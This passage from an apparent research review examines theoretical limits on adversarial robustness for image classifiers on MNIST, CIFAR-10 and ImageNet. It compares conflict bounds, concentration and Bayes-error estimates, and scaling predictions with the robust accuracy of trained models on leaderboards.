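On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 4.6, the minimum loss is 0.305, and an adversarially trained network had a loss of 0.349 on the training images. At ε = 5.0, the minimum is 0.401 and the network's loss was 0.451. Training on the optimal probabilities instead of the usual labels, with a floor on the probability of the correct class, reduced the network's loss to 0.326 at ε = 4.6 and 0.419 at ε = 5.0.

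These gaps are smaller than the gaps in error rate, so the choice of loss explains only part of the difference. The attack also affects the comparison. A larger network, ResNet-50, had a measured loss of 0.387 at ε = 5.0, below the theoretical minimum of 0.401. If both figures refer to the same images, the attack must have missed some of the worst perturbations, and the networks' true losses are higher than measured.

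On CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget of ε = 1.0, adversarial training did reach the minimum loss of zero on the training images. On test images, the loss was around 1 and the robust accuracy was just above 50%, so the difficulty in this case was generalizing to new images.

A conflict bound of zero doesn't address that difficulty. If no two training images conflict, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image withstands every attack on the training set, but it may still do badly on new images.

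### More than two classes

With three or more classes, conflicts between pairs of images no longer determine the minimum error. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to this case.

Consider three images from three different classes, each a distance s from the other two. Under ℓ2, any two of them can be perturbed to the same input once ε reaches 0.5s, but all three can be only once ε reaches s/√3, or about 0.58s. For ε between these values, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible classes at each shared input is right half the time on every image, so its error is 1/2. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input can be right under attack on only one of the three images, so its error is at least 2/3. Once all three images can be perturbed to the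 same input, random choices no longer help, and the minimum error is 2/3 for both kinds of classifier.

Dai and colleagues therefore record every group of images from different classes that can all be perturbed into the same image. For each image, q is the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under attack, and the values of q in each group must add up to at most 1. Solving a linear program gives the largest possible average of q, and one minus this average is the exact minimum error for the sample. Computing the minimum for classifiers that make no random choices is NP-hard when there are more than two classes, which means no efficient algorithm is known.

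To find the groups under ℓ2, they calculate the radius of the smallest sphere that encloses the images. The group shares a perturbed image if this radius is at most ε. With ten classes, a group can contain up to ten images, and the number of possible groups is enormous. Dai and colleagues therefore bracket the minimum between two bounds:

- **Lower bound.** They include only groups up to a certain size. Leaving out groups removes constraints, so the calculated error can only be too low.
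- **Upper bound.** They use a version of the Caro–Wei theorem. If we put the images in random order and keep each one that comes before all the images it conflicts with, no two of the kept images conflict. An image with d conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d + 1).

In the example on the line, the simple form of the upper bound keeps an average of 4.33 of the six points. This proves that the minimum error is at most 28%; the true value is 17%. Dai and colleagues get a tighter bound by favouring images with a high q in the linear program's solution.

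The table gives the computing times for all ten CIFAR-10 classes at ε = 4, using the full training set.

| Calculation | What it gives | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | Lower bound | 188 seconds |
| Groups of up to three | Lower bound | 2.9 hours |
| Groups of up to four | Lower bound | Unfinished after 24 hours |
| All 45 two-class problems, combined | Looser lower bound | 328 seconds |
| Caro–Wei | Upper bound | 192 seconds |

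The calculation that needed the least compute was usually sufficient. At ε = 3 on CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them didn't change the bound. In three-class problems, groups of three made a difference only when the minimum error exceeded about 40%. The upper and lower bounds nearly coincided at small budgets and began to separate at budgets of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10.

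The number of conflicts does not reliably predict the minimum error, because misclassifying a single image can resolve its conflicts with thousands of others. The conflicts are also unevenly spread among the classes. At ε = 3 on MNIST, the digit pairs 4–9 and 7–9 had much higher minimum errors than any other pair. At ε = 4 on CIFAR-10, birds and deer had the highest minimum error of any pair.

Trained networks were further from the minimum error than in the two-class experiments. On a problem with planes, birds and ships, a network trained with TRADES had an error of about 60% on its training images at a budget where the minimum was near zero. Wider networks helped only at ε = 1. Removing the images that even the best classifier cannot fully protect didn't help: at ε = 3, the error over all training images rose from 57% to 64%.

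The best networks with certified robustness also had high errors. On CIFAR-10 their error was 60% at a budget of 1.0 and 80% at 2.0, and on MNIST it was 27% at 1.52 and 44% at 2.0. Dai and colleagues report a minimum error of zero in all four cases.

### How far apart are the classes?

Conflicts are so rare at the usual budgets because images of different classes are far apart. For each image, Dai and colleagues measured the ℓ2 distance to the nearest image of any other class. The class averages range from 4.33 for the digit 1 to 7.07 for the digit 0 on MNIST, and from 8.22 for deer to 10.91 for trucks on CIFAR-10. A deer image at the average distance has no conflicts until ε exceeds 4.1.

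The ℓ2 results also imply that the minimum adversarial error for CIFAR-10's ten classes is zero at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An ℓ∞ perturbation of that size has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so an ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 2.0 can make any such perturbation, and the minimum error against that adversary is zero.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) examined this separation in four image datasets. It calls a dataset r-separated if images with different labels are always at least 2r apart, and found that r was much larger than the usual budget in all four. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) summarizes the measured separation as normally three to seven times the usual budget. Two images conflict only if they are at most two budgets apart, so even a separation of three budgets leaves no conflicts.

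If a whole distribution is r-separated, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to every perturbation smaller than r. This is the case of the earlier separation theorem with no exceptional images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* proves the result with a function whose output changes at a rate of at most 1/r near the data, and constructs neural networks that are accurate and robust on some of the datasets.

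But the measurements cover only the images in each dataset. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it, so the distribution may be less separated than the dataset, or not separated at all.

### Why a finite sample hides conflicts

Bhagoji and colleagues derived a formula for the minimum error over the whole distribution in one case, where the two classes are equally common and Gaussian with the same covariance. The best classifier then has a flat boundary, and the best attack shifts every image of a class by the same amount towards the other class.

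Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in every direction and the class centres are 4 apart. With an ℓ2 budget of ε ≤ 2, the minimum error is Φ(−(2 − ε)), which is 2.3% without an adversary, 15.9% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 2.

Suppose we estimate the minimum from 5,000 images per class in 3,072 dimensions. Gaussian images of this size are typically about 78 apart, as in the earlier sampling example, and even the closest of the 25 million pairs are about 73 apart, so no two images conflict until ε reaches about 36. At ε = 2 the estimated minimum error is therefore zero, although no classifier can do better than random guessing on the distribution. Collecting more images wouldn't help, because two images conflict at ε = 2 only if they are at most 4 apart, and the probability of that for a given pair is below 10⁻³³⁰⁰.

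The ℓ∞ norm can make the discrepancy even larger. If the difference between the class centres is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, each centre differs from the midpoint by 0.036 in each value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.031, covers most of that distance, so the minimum error rises from 2.3% to about 40%. A sample would again show no conflicts.

Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) compared the sample minimum with the true minimum on artificial Gaussian data. The difference was small in 2 dimensions and much larger in 100. The difference is probably less extreme for photographs, which vary less freely than Gaussian noise, but their results on real images also suggest one. The minimum loss kept rising as they used more images, even though the share of conflicting image pairs barely changed.

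These two findings are compatible. If one pair in 10,000 conflicts, an image has an average of 0.1 conflicts in a sample of 1,000 images per class and 10 in a sample of 100,000 per class. The matching can therefore include a much larger share of the images in the larger sample.

Dai and colleagues ran a direct test on the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7. The table shows the minimum error for three sets of images. The full training set has about 6,000 images per digit, and the other two sets have about 1,000 per digit.

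| ε (ℓ2) | Full training set | 1,000 training images per digit | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3.0 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |
| 4.0 | – | 40.83% | 39.87% |

Using six times as many training images raised the minimum by a quarter at ε = 3.0 and more than doubled it at ε = 2.0, so the bound had not converged, even on simple images with only 784 values.

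The lowest adversarial error on a random sample is, on average, at most the lowest adversarial error on the whole distribution. The classifier that achieves the minimum on the distribution has, on average, the same adversarial error on the sample, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from its expected value. For a sample of m independent images, it implies with 95% confidence that the true minimum is at least the sample minimum minus √(ln 20 / (2m)). This margin is 2.2 percentage points for the 3,000 test images in the table, so at ε = 4.0 every classifier must have an adversarial error of at least 37.6% on these three digits.

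This limit is much stricter than the concentration estimates for MNIST. Mahloujifar and colleagues used a ball search to find an error region that an adversary with a larger budget, 4.74, could reach from only about 10% of the images. The two results are consistent because an ℓ2 budget of 4.0 can turn some digits into blends of a 4 and a 7. The benchmark count still requires the original label for these blends, but the concentration estimates do not.

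The argument doesn't show how quickly the sample minimum approaches the true one. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the 2019 transport paper doesn't describe this relationship, whereas their own estimator has a convergence theorem. So a positive conflict bound is evidence of a real limit on robustness, but a bound of zero is almost no evidence that robust classification of new images is possible.

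*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* replaces the sample with a mixture of Gaussian distributions based on the images, to fill the space between them, and calculates a lower bound on the error for this mixture. With one choice of spread for the Gaussians, the minimum error on the mixture for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 is at least 25% at an ℓ2 budget of 3.

The minimum error depends heavily on the spread of the Gaussians. Suppose a cat image and a dog image are 8 apart and ε is 3, so they don't conflict. If each is the centre of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the minimum error for the pair is Φ(−1), or about 16%. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it is about 0.003%. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every value would obscure the picture. A bound from such a mixture applies to photographs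 only if the mixture resembles the distribution of photographs.

### Limits based on the Bayes error

The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can have on unaltered inputs. It is above zero when the same input can have different labels. If 70% of people who see a blurred picture call it a cat and 30% call it a dog, even the best classifier disagrees with 30% of the labels.

An adversary raises this minimum by bringing the classes closer together. In the Gaussian example, the minimum error rises from the Bayes error of 2.3% without an adversary to 15.9% at ε = 1. The transport formula gives the minimum error for any two classes if we know their distributions.

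*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* uses this idea to estimate a ceiling for real datasets. Making a classifier robust amounts to solving the problem on an altered distribution, in which each image's label applies to its whole neighbourhood. The paper argues that accuracy must fall because this distribution has a different Bayes error. It calculates a ceiling of 67.49% for certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best certified training methods reached 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023, which would leave less than five points to gain.

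This ceiling is far below the 100% that the conflict bound allows at small budgets because of the assumption about overlap between classes. In a sample of distinct images, each image has exactly one label, so the sample's Bayes error is zero. A positive Bayes error has to come from an estimate of how likely each label is at inputs near the sampled images. An estimate that spreads the classes too widely overstates their overlap and makes the ceiling too low. Human judgements like those behind the label-uncertainty scores would also give information about overlap, but only for the unaltered images.

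Another certified result casts doubt on the 67.49% ceiling. Certified accuracies of around 60% on CIFAR-10 usually refer to an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, which limits a perturbation's ℓ2 length to about 0.43. The diffusion classifier mentioned earlier has a reported certified accuracy of 70.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which covers all these perturbations. If the ceiling refers to 2/255, that classifier already exceeds it by about three percentage points. The ceiling would then be an estimate that depends on its model of the data, and other kinds of classifier could do better.

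*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) applies the same reasoning to a weaker requirement, under which a classifier may fail on a small share of the perturbations around an image. The paper derives the best decision rule for this case and shows that its error is at least the Bayes error for full robustness within a much smaller neighbourhood. Overlap between classes therefore still limits accuracy, but the bound is less severe than for an adversary who can always find the worst perturbation.

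## How far are trained models from the estimated limits?

To compare a trained network with an estimated limit, we need a measurement of the network's own robustness. The most robust networks on the standard benchmarks come from adversarial training, which chooses the network's weights θ to minimize the average, over training images x with labels y, of

max { L(f_θ(x + δ), y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε },

where L is the training loss and δ is the perturbation. At each step, an attack looks for a perturbation that raises the loss as much as possible, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten such steps, which made each training step about nine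 times as expensive as an ordinary one.

Researchers measure robust accuracy by attacking every test image and counting those the network still labels correctly. An image is robust only if no perturbation within the budget makes the network mislabel it, and nobody can try every perturbation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, because a stronger attack may still be undiscovered.

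Weak attacks can make a model look far more robust than it is. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper describing the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original publications for almost all the defences in a large study. On the late-2020 leaderboard, four published defences with between 89% and 94% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images had less than 2% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues did better, though its robust accuracy still fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

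Attacks overstate how robust a network is, and a search for error regions understates how robust a classifier could be. Apart from sampling error, the estimated limit minus the measured robustness is therefore a lower bound on the true gap, provided both use the same definition of error. The definitions sometimes differ for perturbations that change what the picture shows.

### The comparisons of 2019

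Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their box search with two networks from Madry and colleagues, raising α to match each network's ordinary error rate. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the network mislabelled 1.20% of unaltered images and 10.70% of attacked ones. The best region the search found had a risk of 1.35% and an adversarial risk of 8.28%. They concluded that this network was close to the intrinsic robustness of MNIST.

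On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified 12.70% of unperturbed images and 52.96% under attacks of up to 8/255. The region contained 14.22% of images, and 29.21% were either in it or within 8/255 of it. The gap of almost 24 points between 52.96% and 29.21% was too large for concentration to explain.

The network looked almost optimal on MNIST because the earlier estimate of the limit was more than six points too high. Prescott and colleagues later found a half space with a risk of 1.25%, almost the same as the network's, and an adversarial risk of only 1.75% at the same budget. The network therefore makes about six times as many errors under attack as concentration requires.

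An ℓ2 comparison in the 2019 paper had already shown a large gap between a trained model and the estimated limit on MNIST. At a budget of 1.5, a network by Schott and colleagues had 1.00% risk and 20% adversarial risk, while an error region formed by a union of 20 balls had 1.08% risk and 2.12% adversarial risk.

The CIFAR-10 comparison understated the gap for two reasons. AutoAttack fools the network on about 56% of images rather than 53%, and expanding the boxes adds 15 points to the region's risk, whereas the half-space estimate that Zhang and Evans later calculated at 8% risk adds only about two points.

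### The gap on current leaderboards

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose quickly at first. By late 2020, the top model on RobustBench, a WideResNet (a common type of image network), had reached 65.87%. The best model in Zhang and Evans's 2022 comparison was still at 66%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. The 98 models date from 2018 to 2024.

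The table sets trained models beside the estimates for the nearest available error rate. "Clean error" is the error rate on unaltered images.

| Dataset and budget | Trained model | Clean error | Robust accuracy | Estimated limit | Risk used for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Madry and colleagues | 1.20% | 89.30% | 98.25% (half space) | 1.25% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | Schott and colleagues | 1.00% | 80.00% | 97.88% (balls) | 1.08% |
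| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 6.4% | 75.28% | about 90% (half space) | 8% |
| | | | | about 82% (with labels) | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16, best in late 2020 | 5.26% | 80.53% | 93.51% (balls) | 5.41% |
| | | | | 91.70% (with labels) | 5.36% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Average of 30 models | 26.88% | 46.69% | No estimate | – |

Every estimate in the table uses an error region slightly larger than the model's clean error. Intrinsic robustness cannot increase as the minimum risk rises, so the limit at the model's own error rate is at least as high as the figure shown. For the best CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞, the limit without labels is between about 90% and the trivial ceiling of 93.6%, so the gap between the model and the limit is 15 to 18 points. With the label-uncertainty constraint, the gap is at least seven points and could be as large as 18.

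Newer models can only have narrowed the 13-point ℓ2 gap of 2020. Bunzel reports that the 20 models in this ranking average 76.36% robust accuracy, which is still below the 2020 leader.

No concentration estimate appears to exist for full ImageNet, but the earlier single-pixel calculation for CIFAR-10 suggests what the result would be. With the same standard deviation of 0.25, a half space that thresholds one pixel value and contains 26.88% of the images, matching the average model's error rate, would grow to about 29% at a budget of 4/255. A classifier with that error rate could then have about 71% robust accuracy, compared with the 47% that the models reach. The calculation does not depend on the number of pixels, so higher resolution would not by itself lower the limit.

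Matching α to a model's clean error also treats that error as given. Robust models usually have much higher clean error than ordinary ones. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison has 99.5% clean accuracy, 5.9 points more than the most robust model. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 77.94%, about 13 points below the best ordinary model. When robust models are compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, the average difference is 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and 8.5 on ImageNet. Concentration does not explain these extra errors either, because it limits robustness at a given risk but sets no minimum for the risk itself.

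### A predicted plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues predicted the CIFAR-10 plateau from 238 training runs, using networks of 6 to 316 million parameters and 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, whose quality, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. FID compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower values indicate better generators.

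They then fitted formulas for the loss on attacked test images. For perfect synthetic data, with an FID of zero, two of their three approaches use the same form:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a, b and E are constants fitted to the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become. For lower-quality data, the formulas raise E and make additional images less useful. One of the formulas also predicted the loss accurately on two sets of synthetic images that the researchers had left out of the fit.

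The fitted value of E was 0.48 or 0.52. When Bartoldson and colleagues converted the predicted losses to accuracy, robust accuracy levelled off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best model used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations, about a billion times fewer.

The formulas were useful at scales close to the experiments. They showed that the previous best model, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its computing budget. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same budget, reached 71.59%.

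The plateau is much less certain. It depends on an extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude and on a formula that allows for a minimum loss. Their other approach fits a power law with no minimum, so it predicts no plateau. Even if the formula is right, E describes only WideResNets trained with this method.

### Attacks that change what people see

Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people could do better than 90%. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the originals.

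If people would correctly label the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%. GPT-4's would be 85.31% under the same assumption. The human average implies that the raters agreed with the original label on about 64% of the images that fooled the network.

The close agreement between 90.46% and the predicted plateau is weak evidence for a common limit. There were only three raters, all from the team that made the prediction. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so they also disagreed with the dataset's label on more than a tenth of the originals. Those disagreements, which the attack did not cause, account for three or four of the 9.5 points of human error. Perturbations designed to fool the network also may not be the ones that would fool people most.

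To separate label changes from ordinary mistakes, Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 (7.3% of the whole test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, about 280 images, the network and a majority of the raters chose the same wrong class. The remaining invalid images no longer clearly showed any object.

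The benchmark and the error-region definition count errors differently on these images. When everyone sees a different class in the attacked image than in the original, the benchmark still requires the original label, so a classifier with perfect benchmark robustness would have to contradict people. When the attacked image shows nothing recognizable, the error-region definition has no true label to compare with the classifier's answer.

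Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible applies only to classifiers that agree with people. A classifier could, in principle, score 100% on the benchmark by giving every attacked image its original label, unless the images conflict. In the conflict calculations, the minimum error for the CIFAR-10 images at this budget was zero. But if the attacked images could pass for real photographs of the wrong class, the distribution contains conflicts that the dataset is too small to show. The 280 images are some evidence of such conflicts.

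Label changes also affect the gap between trained models and the estimated limits. The models' robust accuracies use the benchmark count, while the concentration estimates use error regions. If we accept the raters' labels for the 280 images on which people and the network agreed, the error-region count would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to at most about 76.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing all 727 invalid images from the benchmark, which raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. Each change narrows the gap to the half-space estimate but does not close it.

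### Explanations for the remaining gap

A shortage of training data is the explanation with the strongest experimental support. On the late-2020 leaderboard, a WideResNet-70-16 trained only on CIFAR-10 had 57.14% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ and 74.50% under ℓ2. With extra training data, the same architecture had 65.87% and 80.53%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% under ℓ∞ with synthetic images alone, and their best model was trained on 500 million samples, 10,000 times the size of the original training set. The two-class experiments on CIFAR-10 also fit this explanation, since the difficulty there was generalizing to new images.

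More data of the current quality would probably not be enough. The fitted formulas predict that better synthetic images would lower the minimum loss, but that this training method would still plateau even with perfect images.

Larger networks help mainly when there are enough images to train them. On the 2020 leaderboard, without extra data, a WideResNet-34-20 had 56.82% robust accuracy and the larger WideResNet-70-16 had 57.14%. With extra data, moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy from 62.76% to 65.87%. According to the formulas of Bartoldson and colleagues, parameters and training images should grow at about the same rate when the data is high quality. So a lack of capacity explains some of the gap, but adding parameters without adding images can waste computing power.

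Computational hardness would mean that a robust classifier exists but no practical algorithm can find it, a possibility that Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open. The artificial distributions mentioned earlier do not show this, because what prevents learning a robust classifier there is the limited number of examples, not computing time. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations does not establish hardness either, because it only covers scaling up one method. For photographs, computational hardness remains a possible explanation, but there is no direct evidence for it.

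Ambiguous images account for part of the gap, as the label-uncertainty estimate suggested, and the human study separately indicates how much. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network made 1,997 more errors on attacked images than on unaltered ones, and 727 of the attacked images it got wrong were invalid. Even if all 727 were among the additional errors, about two thirds of the lost accuracy would come from images that people could still recognize.

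Salvatore and colleagues offer an explanation based on the networks themselves. For each class, they studied the set of all inputs to which a network assigns that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the network's confidence until it passed the threshold. They then measured how many dimensions the samples filled, using the participation ratio

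(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal component. The ratio equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and the number of pixel values if it is the same in every direction.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a large set comes close to every image, so a small perturbation can move a picture into the wrong class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, but even the most robust networks' sets had a much higher dimension than real images.

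This explanation fits the theory of intrinsic robustness well. Large regions of noise-like inputs add nothing to a network's risk, but an adversary can still use them, as the attacks on networks trained on generated images suggested. A network can therefore have low risk even though its error region almost surrounds the data, and even though another region with the same risk would leave it much less exposed to attack.

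The evidence that high dimension causes fragility is weaker. Salvatore and colleagues calculate the distance from a random point to an ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions. The average squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Even the smaller value corresponds to a distance of about 7, while an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. The toy model gives the right direction of the effect but does not explain perturbations as small as those that fool real networks.

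The sampling method may also create part of the correlation. The search starts from random noise, which varies equally in all directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples remain almost as spread out as the noise. A more robust network needs larger changes, which could lower the measured dimension. The measurement and the attack may therefore detect the same sensitivity to small changes. The results for CLIP are consistent with this, since a meaningless string of letters produced a set with about as many dimensions as descriptions of real scenes did.
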